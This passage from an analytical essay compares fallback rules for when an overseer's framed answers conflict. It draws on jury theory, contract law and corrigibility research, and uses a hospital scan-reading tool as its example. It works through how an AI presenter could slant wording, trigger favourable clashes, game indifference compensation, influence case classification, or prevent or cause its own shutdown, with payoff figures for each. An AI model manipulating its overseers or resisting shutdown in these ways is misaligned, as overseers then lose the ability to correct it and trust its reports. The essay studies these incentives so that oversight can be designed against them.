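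By the same argument, a reviewer who knows that all her colleagues must approve may discount her own doubts. Whether people reason like this is less certain. Kellogg Insight's *Judging the Jury Vote* reports that preliminary experiments supported the theory's predictions. It also reports that Feddersen describes the theory as an abstract model, which leaves out deliberation, and doesn't recommend abolishing unanimity on that basis. *A Bayesian Model of Voting in Juries* (Duggan and Martinelli, 1998) lets jurors perceive degrees of evidence instead of a simple sign of guilt or innocence, and derives a condition under which unanimity is biased towards convicting the innocent.

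Coughlan (2000), in *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts*, replies that the argument depends on what follows a split. In most American criminal trials, a divided jury "hangs", and the case can go to a new trial. A juror's vote then matters in two situations. If everyone else votes to convict, she chooses between a conviction and a mistrial, and if everyone else votes to acquit, she chooses between an acquittal and a mistrial. Her vote can therefore matter even when the other votes don't point towards guilt, and a lone vote to acquit doesn't free the defendant. Coughlan finds that, under fairly general conditions, jurors who expect each other to vote honestly have no reason to do otherwise. When they vote honestly, unanimity produces fewer errors than any other rule. He reaches the same conclusion for jurors who can talk before voting.

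The part of his reply that relies on mistrials is fragile. Kojima and Takagi (2010), in *A theory of hung juries and informative voting*, consider later jurors who know that earlier juries hung. Under any voting rule, such jurors can't all be expected to vote on their own impressions, unless those impressions are exactly as reliable for guilty defendants as for innocent ones. A second panel of radiologists could be in a similar position if they know that the first was divided, which is a reason not to tell them.

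So the fallback can affect how honestly judges vote, as well as what happens when they disagree. If the hospital keeps the present setting when its panel is divided, the panel resembles Feddersen and Pesendorfer's jury. Sending the case to a new panel makes it more like Coughlan's jury, but gives a presenter that can prevent refusals another chance to win.

### Hung juries and uneven thresholds

In *Nonunanimous Acquittals*, Povilonis (2026) objects to hung juries for much the same reason. In 49 US states, a jury in a serious criminal case must be unanimous both to convict and to acquit. Prosecutors therefore need to persuade only one juror of the defendant's guilt to prevent an acquittal. The defence can likewise prevent a conviction with one juror, but Povilonis argues that a mistrial helps prosecutors more, because they may try the defendant again.

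He puts the number of hung juries in American criminal trials at about 8,000 a year. That estimate is a couple of decades old and doesn't show what share of juries hang. Povilonis notes that data on hung-jury rates are hard to gather. The rate would depend on both the voting rule and how judges respond to disagreement. Judges often send a deadlocked jury back with an instruction to try again, and some in earlier centuries reportedly locked jurors in unheated rooms without food or drink until they agreed. Pressing a radiologist to make her answers match would also reduce clashes, but the matching answers would then be poor evidence of what she thinks.

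Changing the size of the panel is another way to get more verdicts. Guerra, Luppi and Parisi (2020), in *Accuracy of Verdicts under Different Jury Sizes and Voting Rules*, find that either a large jury without a unanimity rule or a small unanimous jury can give accurate verdicts without too many hung juries. If each reviewer would independently approve a good proposal 90% of the time, a panel of nine that must be unanimous would approve it 39% of the time, a unanimous panel of three 73%, and a panel of nine that needs only seven votes 95%. The last panel approves good proposals most often but needs three times as many people as the small one, which matters when reviewers are scarce.

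A conviction in Oregon needs the votes of all 12 jurors, but an acquittal needs only 10. If each juror independently favoured acquittal with probability 95%, a jury would acquit 98% of the time under this rule, compared with 54% if acquittals had to be unanimous. Real jurors deliberate, so their votes aren't independent. Povilonis defends the difference in thresholds by arguing that only the government has to prove anything. An acquittal means that it failed to do so, and one juror's belief in the defendant's guilt doesn't change that. When a tool proposes a change, a hospital could apply the same reasoning and require more frames to approve the change than to refuse it.

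Let a be the number of votes needed to approve a proposal and r the number needed to refuse it, out of n. As long as a + r is greater than n, the number of possible splits that produce no verdict is

a + r − n − 1.

A jury that must be unanimous either way has 12 + 12 − 12 − 1 = 11 possible vote splits that produce no verdict. An Oregon jury has 9, and nine frames with a threshold of six on both sides have 2. The hospital can eliminate these splits by accepting five frames out of nine on either side, but then one changed answer can turn a narrow refusal into an approval. It can also eliminate them by requiring six frames to approve and only four to refuse. A proposal that the radiologist favours in five frames out of nine then fails, and the present setting stays. The status quo is still the fallback, although the records call the result a refusal. A supermajority rule changes which cases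 need a fallback and how many answers a presenter must influence to reach it, but the hospital still has to decide what happens when support falls short.

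## Which fallback rules leave a presenter least to gain?

A presenter that wants a change has least to gain when conflicting verdicts leave the last approved option in force with no further hearing, and when someone else writes the descriptions in a fixed form. This combination is an inference from contract law and AI safety research, and nobody appears to have tested it as a whole. It works less well against a presenter that opposes change, because the fallback keeps things as they are.

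In the earlier trigger example, the scan-reading tool raised the clash rate by 40 percentage points. Each extra clash was worth 4 to it, so it gained 1.6 per case before costs. If the hospital makes each clash worth 1 instead of 4, the gain falls to 0.4. Limiting the rise to 10 points also cuts the gain to 0.4, and doing both cuts it to 0.1. Two imperfect remedies can therefore work well together if one reduces the value of each extra clash and the other reduces the number of extra clashes.

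### Resolving ambiguity against the presenter

Contract law has rules that make unclear drafting unprofitable. A default rule tells a court how to fill a gap in a contract, and a *penalty default* fills it in a way that at least one party dislikes (Boardman 2013, *Penalty Default Rules in Insurance Law*). This is supposed to make people write their own term and so reveal information. Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner introduced the idea in *Filling Gaps in Incomplete Contracts*. A standard example is the rule that a carrier who delivers late owes only the losses it could have foreseen, so a customer with unusually much at stake has a reason to warn the carrier beforehand. According to Boardman, legal scholars still dispute which rules, if any, are true penalty defaults.

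Two other legal rules work similarly. Courts often read an unclear term against the party that drafted it, especially in insurance policies. When a party fails to produce evidence it controls, a court may infer that the evidence would have hurt that party's case, which lawyers call an adverse inference.

The hospital could treat every clash as a refusal. If the tool withheld the scans on which the two settings disagree, the hospital could also assume that those scans count against the new setting. The tool would then gain nothing by turning a refusal into a clash, and would lose 10 by turning an approval into one. The hospital could further discourage attempts with a penalty, such as barring the tool from making proposals for three months.

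A penalty is hard to target because the hospital can rarely show who caused a clash. It can instead penalise the presenter for every clash, much as courts can read an unclear term against its drafter without proving bad faith, but this also punishes honest presenters of hard questions.

Suppose that an honestly described proposal produces a clash half the time, that the radiologist approves 10% of the time when her answers agree, and that the penalty costs the tool 3. The tool's average payoff from submitting the proposal is

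0.5 × (10% × 10) − 0.5 × 3 = −1,

so it does better to keep the proposal to itself. If it slants every description the same way and cuts the clash rate to 10%, its payoff rises to 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6, even if her approval rate stays the same. Hiding the difficulty is worth 1.6 to the tool with the penalty and only 0.4 without it.

A closer copy of a penalty default would let the tool escape the penalty by warning the hospital that a question is hard. That helps only if the tool loses less by warning than by taking the penalty. A customer might not tell a carrier how much is at stake if the carrier would then charge more, and a tool likewise might not warn the hospital if flagged proposals get a stricter review. For ordinary clashes, the hospital should probably just refuse the proposal, and penalize the tool only when there is separate evidence of manipulation.

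Resolving a clash against the presenter also requires knowing what the presenter wants, because a refusal, like inaction, suits a tool that prefers the present setting. *Shutdown-seeking AI* (Goldstein, 2024) considers an extreme case, an AI whose goal is its own shutdown. The paper proposes this goal as a safety measure, since an AI that escaped control would switch itself off instead of harming people. But shutdown would reward such an AI, so it could have a reason to manipulate people into switching it off. Goldstein argues that this problem is less serious than it looks. A hospital unsure of its tool's preferences could choose a consequence that has little to do with the outcome, such as having its own staff describe the options next time.

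### Making the presenter indifferent

If the fallback were worth exactly as much to the presenter as the verdict it replaces, the presenter would have no reason to cause or prevent a clash. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) studies this idea in agents with a shutdown button. The goal is an agent that shuts down when someone presses the button but doesn't try to influence whether anyone does. The paper shows that an agent gains by preventing the press if shutdown is worth too little to it, and gains by causing the press if shutdown is worth too much, perhaps by doing harm on purpose so that people want to stop it. A presenter's incentives have the same structure, with a clash in place of the button press.

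An invented example shows how accurate the values have to be. An agent's work is worth 10 if nobody presses the button, and the chance of a press is 50%. The agent can lower that chance to 10% or raise it to 90%, but either manipulation makes its work slightly less valuable.

| Value lost by manipulating | Agent prevents the press if shutdown is worth less than | Agent causes the press if shutdown is worth more than |
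|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.75 | 10.25 |
| 0.1 | 9.78 | 10.03 |

A rough estimate is good enough when manipulation takes a lot of effort, but the estimate has to be nearly exact when manipulation takes almost none, as a change of wording may. It also has to be updated as circumstances change. Soares and colleagues point out that an agent that starts out indifferent to shutdown has a reason to avoid it after winning the lottery.

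Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, had proposed a way to do this without estimating the values from outside. He imagines an AI next to explosives that people can detonate if it turns against them. Setting the value of an explosion equal to the value of defection would require knowing what defection is worth to the AI. His method instead calculates the adjustment from the AI's own utility function u. Take all the possible worlds that share one history up to some random event, let E₁ be those in which the event happens and E₀ those in which it doesn't, and write U for expected utility within each group. The new utility function v leaves worlds in E₀ alone, and for each world ω in E₁ it is

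v(ω) = u(ω) − U(E₁) + U(E₀).

Both groups then have the same expected utility, so the AI gains nothing by making the event more or less likely. The designers don't have to understand u, but they must be able to check and change it. A hospital that buys a finished tool can do neither, and a trained AI system may have no explicit utility function to change.

Even perfect compensation can go wrong if the agent can choose *when* the event happens. Soares and colleagues describe an agent that gets 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. Whenever someone presses its button, the agent receives whatever it could have expected without a press. If it only watches the coin, it expects 5. If it builds an arm that presses the button on tails, the button stays unpressed only on heads, so the compensation rises to 10 and the agent gets 10 whichever way the coin lands.

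A tool that could cause clashes selectively would be in the same position. Suppose the radiologist would approve 30% of its proposals, and the tool's developer compensates it after each clash with the average value of a consistent verdict, which is 3. If the tool turned every refusal into a clash, only approvals would remain among the consistent verdicts, and both the compensation and the tool's average payoff would rise to 10.

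A better approach is to base the reward on events the agent can't influence, which *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) calls *unriggable*. In the paper's example, a robot at a concert is supposed to give wristbands to people old enough to drink, and later earns a reward for each drink it serves to someone with a wristband. It earns about 0.5 per person on average if it gives wristbands only to people who look old enough, and 0.99 if it gives them to everybody, so it gives them to everybody. One remedy is to reward a drink according to whether the person would have had a wristband if the robot had always checked identity cards. Another is to count only drinks served to people whose cards a human checks. The human checks a random 1% of the people whose cards the robot didn't check, whether or not the robot judged them correctly. With either reward,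 the robot serves only people it believes are old enough.

The tool's developer could copy this by scoring the tool only on a random sample of cases in which the hospital wrote the descriptions itself. Clashes the tool caused in other cases wouldn't affect its score. This is an inference from the concert example. The method works only if the developer trains the tool on that score and the hospital's own descriptions usually produce a consistent verdict.

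Another drawback of indifference is that the agent has no reason to protect the mechanism that controls it. Soares and colleagues prove that their indifferent agent will accept any improvement to its ordinary work, however small, even if the change badly damages its ability to shut down. An indifferent tool might delete the radiologist's earlier answers to save disk space, and without them nobody could detect a clash. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) adds that an exactly indifferent agent's choices are often undefined, which makes its behaviour hard to rely on.

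Some researchers reply that protecting the mechanism should come before everything else. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) ranks the agent's goals strictly, so that leaving the shutdown channel intact outweighs any amount of success at the task. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) likewise treats the shutdown command as an emergency stop whose value doesn't depend on the task. But Soares and colleagues had warned that an agent that puts protecting shutdown above everything else might waste resources repeatedly checking that it could still shut down.

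*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) proposes a small reward in place of a strict ranking. In one test, an agent has to cross a tile that may trigger a shutdown request, and a button elsewhere disables all such requests. The agent makes a detour to press the button if designers penalise refusing a request, and goes back to trigger more requests if they reward accepting one. Hudson instead lets the agent refuse without penalty, which makes the detour pointless, and rewards each action as though the agent had refused, plus a small bonus for accepting. Suppose the direct route is worth 10, the detour 9 and the bonus 0.1. Taking the direct route and accepting requests earns 10.1, more than any other option. The method also requires the agent to consider only its immediate reward, so that it has no stake in its own future. The agent could still tamper when doing so wouldn't reduce its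 reward, as Hudson acknowledges, so the hospital would still need to keep its records where the tool can't easily reach them.

Researchers disagree about how much performance such designs sacrifice. Hudson claims to avoid any loss, while *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) argues that technical solutions in this field reduce performance considerably. Thorstad also questions whether an agent should always avoid causing its own shutdown, since encouraging shutdown would be good if the agent's actions were about to cause a catastrophe. Encouraging a clash can also be good. A tool that shows the radiologist an important trade-off may make her answers disagree, and the hospital should want it to do so.

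### Drawing lots

Letting chance decide what follows a clash may not make a presenter lose interest in clashes, because a presenter that cares about its expected payoff assigns the lottery a value. If a draw after each clash gives the new setting a probability ρ of winning, the fallback is worth 10ρ to the tool. With a fair coin, it is worth 5, more than the certain trial.

The table assumes, as before, that 30% of the radiologist's consistent verdicts are approvals and that the tool can raise the clash rate by 40 percentage points.

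| Chance that the draw favours the new setting | Gain from causing clashes indiscriminately | Gain from replacing only refusals |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | −1.2 | 0 |
| 10% | −0.8 | 0.4 |
| 30% | 0 | 1.2 |
| 50% | 0.8 | 2.0 |

A presenter that can choose its cases gains from any random draw it has some chance of winning. The gain disappears only if the draw always results in refusal, and then the outcome is no longer random. A risk-averse presenter would gain less than these figures, but an organisation shouldn't count on its presenter being risk-averse.

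Armstrong recommends a quantum measurement, or a coin toss in a chaotic environment, as the random event in his method, partly to keep its probability fixed. Even if a hospital used an equally secure draw, the tool could still influence whether the draw took place.

Picking one frame at random and following its answer doesn't help either. If the tool has a 30% chance of turning each refusal into an approval, this rule gives it a 30% chance of getting the new setting. Refusing whenever two frames give different answers would cut that chance to 9%.

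Chance is more useful for choosing who reviews a case because, like a fixed rota, it stops the tool from always getting the most lenient officer. The hospital can also choose cases for independent review before anyone sees the answers. If it picks one case in six at random, the tool can't make a review more likely by causing a clash. Clashes that nobody reviews still need a fallback rule, and choosing an answer at random is no better than refusal.

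### Having someone else write the frames

The hospital could stop the tool from choosing the wording by using a fixed template for every proposal to change a setting. The template would show detections, misses and false alarms side by side, with figures from the hospital's own records. When a case doesn't fit the template, a member of staff who hasn't read the tool's description could write the frames. Zhang and colleagues' results with AI advisers suggest that stating the chances of success and failure together can reduce how often answers change with the framing to about the level of noise, though nobody has shown the same for human overseers.

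The tool could still look for settings the radiologist is torn about, and her answers might then clash however carefully the staff worded the question. A template can also leave out unusual facts about a case. If the new setting misses bleeds mainly in small children, figures for all patients would not show this. Letting the tool add a note would solve that problem but give it back some control over the wording. The hospital could instead require the tool to report such facts to the staff member, who would decide how to include them in every frame.

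Whoever writes the frames is also a presenter with their own preferences. A doctor who disliked the tool could word a template so that proposals usually failed. The hospital can reduce this risk by having people with different views approve the templates before they know which proposals will use them. Writing frames also takes time. If a group of hospitals handles 60 questions a day and each takes ten minutes, the writing takes ten hours a day, so most cases would have to use a ready-made template.

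A more basic objection is that controlling the wording leaves the presenter's incentive in place. An able presenter whose descriptions no longer matter may find another way to confuse the overseer. Hudson argues that designers can't list every way an agent might block a shutdown request, and should therefore discourage all of them at once. Soares and colleagues make the same point with a toaster that burns bread, whose designers should fix the heating coil rather than add a refrigerating element to compete with it.

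The people who run a hospital usually have no access to the tool's motives, but they do control their own forms. Independent frames can also limit unintended damage, such as a clash caused by a clumsy description. They are probably most useful alongside automatic refusal after a clash, which removes much of the incentive to look for other methods.

### Capping how often answers may be rejected

An organisation could also limit how many of an overseer's answers anyone may set aside. The most precise version comes from research on *debate*, in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers to a question too hard for a person to judge directly. The systems break the question into smaller ones until a person can answer one.

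The method fails if the debaters lead the person to questions that people systematically get wrong. In 2025, UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, proposed a way to tolerate some of these errors. It assumes that people are wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions, but that nobody knows which. One debater, Alice, tries to show that a statement is true, and the other, Bob, tries to show that it is false. The procedure is:

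1. Bob chooses a rule R that marks some questions for rejection, with R(x) = 1 if he marks question x.
2. He may mark at most a fraction ε of questions. If μ is the distribution from which questions come, the limit is P(R(x) = 1) ≤ ε for x drawn from μ.
3. Alice and Bob debate as usual. When a person answers a marked question, Bob may replace the answer with any answer he likes.
4. The judge decides the debate using the answers as they then stand.

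If both debaters have unlimited ability, Alice can win only if she has an argument that survives errors on any fraction ε of questions. An argument that depends on one human answer fails if Bob marks that question. Suppose there are 10,000 equally likely questions and ε is 1%, so Bob can mark 100. If Alice has 101 lines of argument that share no questions, each sufficient on its own, at least one will survive.

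Bob can't write down a rule covering every possible question, so UK AISI suggests saving a copy of him after he has seen the statement under debate. The debate system asks this copy, called Cliff, whether to reject each question, and resets it after each one so that earlier answers can't affect later ones. Testers sample questions from μ to check that Cliff doesn't reject too many. One difficulty is that Cliff must have planned for the whole debate in advance. The proposal also leaves open how well the method works when the debaters have limited ability.

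A deeper problem is deciding which questions to count when measuring ε. If μ covers the questions people normally face, they may well be right on 99% of them. But trained debaters could steer the debate towards strange questions, most of which fall within the other 1%. If μ instead covers the questions debaters ask, the organisation can observe μ from the debaters' behaviour, but has less reason to believe that people are usually right about such questions. UK AISI leaves this problem open.

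A commenter on the proposal objects that even a tiny fraction may cover every question that matters. For example, a debate might be about whether a particular computer program ever stops running, with a perfect source of answers about all programs in place of the human. Only a tiny share of all possible questions are relevant to that program, so Bob can rewrite the answer to every relevant one. In the example with 10,000 questions, if only 20 are relevant to the statement, Bob can mark them all with 80 to spare. The objection assumes that Bob chooses his rule after learning what the debate is about, as he does in the version with Cliff. One possible fix is to measure ε over only the questions relevant to each statement, but someone would then have to decide which questions are relevant.

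Another question was how to choose ε without knowing the right answers. UK AISI replied that experts with more time can sometimes give better answers, which would show roughly how often the ordinary ones are wrong if μ is known. Otherwise, developers could raise ε until the system stops making progress on useful tasks, then lower it slightly. UK AISI concedes that this option "isn't amazing". It finds the largest error rate the system can tolerate while remaining useful, but the actual error rate could be higher.

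In the debate, only Alice's opponent can reject answers, so a rejection never helps Alice. A hospital that allowed each tool a quota of clashes would instead give that right to the tool, which might exploit it. At the earlier noise rate of 18 clashes in 100 cases, an honest tool would exceed a cap of 26 by chance less than 2% of the time. But the cap would leave a dishonest tool about eight extra clashes, which it could save for its most valuable proposals.

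The hospital also needs a rule for clashes above the cap. If it refuses those proposals, the cap limits the damage. If it asks the radiologist to pick the answer she prefers, the tool may gain more after reaching the cap than before. Giving the rejections to an opponent, as in the debate, avoids both difficulties. A second AI system or a sceptical colleague could strike out a few of the answers that favour a proposal, which would then pass only if enough support remained. The number of answers they may strike out would still need a limit, because anyone who wanted to block every change could abuse that right.

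### Choosing the fallback case by case

No single fallback suits every decision. Soares and colleagues find no simple answer to what shutting down should mean for an agent constructing a building. Stopping all the heavy machinery at once might endanger people nearby, and taking the building down safely could require parts of the agent to keep running for days. Thorstad defines the shutdown problem relative to particular circumstances for a similar reason.

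A hospital could sort its decisions by whether it can undo the change and whether delay does serious harm:

| | Delay does little harm | Delay does serious harm |
|---|---|---|
| **The hospital can undo the change** | Keep the last approved setting | Run a short trial on the hospital's terms |
| **The hospital can't undo the change** | Wait for a named piece of evidence until a fixed date, then refuse | Escalate, and refuse if no reviewer is free in time |

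Matching the fallback to the kind of case saves the scarce reviewer for cases where haste and caution conflict, and limits waiting to cases where it may be useful. But it also gives the presenter a reason to influence how cases are classified. Suppose the tool gains 0 from a clash if the hospital keeps the last approved setting, 1 if it waits, 2 if it escalates and 4 if it runs a trial. If the four kinds of case are equally common, the tool gains 1.75 per clash on average. If the tool can decide how the hospital classifies its proposals, it gains 4 from every clash.

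It may be able to do so through framing, because the answer to "can we undo this?" depends on what "this" means. The hospital can restore the old setting in a minute, but it can't undo the harm to a patient whose bleed the new setting missed. A description that mentions only the setting makes the change look reversible. Framing can also change how serious the harm from delay seems, since the same extra false alarms can sound trivial per scan and serious per year. If the hospital puts these questions to the radiologist in several frames, her answers may conflict, and the hospital then needs another fallback rule to decide which of the original ones applies.

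Classifying cases by facts that staff can check reduces the problem. Before anyone submits a proposal, the hospital can record whether it holds a working copy of the old setting, how long restoring it took in the last drill, and how many patients the change would affect before the first review. It can also decide in advance that harm to patients counts as irreversible. Any case that staff still can't classify should go in the category that benefits the presenter least. This brings back the drawbacks of resolving ambiguity against presenters, but only for those few cases. A hospital without good records would do better with a single rule, because presenters then can't choose among fallbacks.

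### How the remedies compare

The table compares these remedies against four ways to exploit a fallback rule. A presenter can use a bad fallback as a threat, trigger a fallback it likes, keep requesting hearings until it wins, or overload the reviewers. Most entries are inferences from arguments in this and earlier sections, and experiments with real overseers could change them.

| Remedy | Threat | Trigger | Repeated hearings | Saturation |
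|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resolve clashes against the presenter | Worse if refusal also hurts the overseer | Removes the gain if the presenter wants change | Stops them if the refusal is final | Helps, since refusal needs no reviewer |
| Make the presenter indifferent | Little effect | Removes the gain if the values are right and the presenter can't choose when clashes happen | Removes the gain if compensation covers the whole series | Removes the motive, but noise can still fill the queue |
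| Draw lots | Depends on how much the overseer dislikes the possible results | Leaves a gain unless the draw always ends in refusal | Stops them if the draw is final | Helps, since a draw needs no reviewer |
| Have others write the frames | Helps if they also describe the fallback | Makes clashes harder to cause | Makes rehearings rarer | Fewer clashes, but writing takes staff time |
| Cap rejections | Little effect | Limits the number of clashes, but not their value | Helps if each rehearing counts towards the cap | Helps if each presenter has its own cap |
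| Choose the fallback case by case | Helps the hospital avoid harmful fallbacks | Worse if the presenter can influence the classification | Helps if every category has a deadline | Saves reviewers for urgent, irreversible cases |
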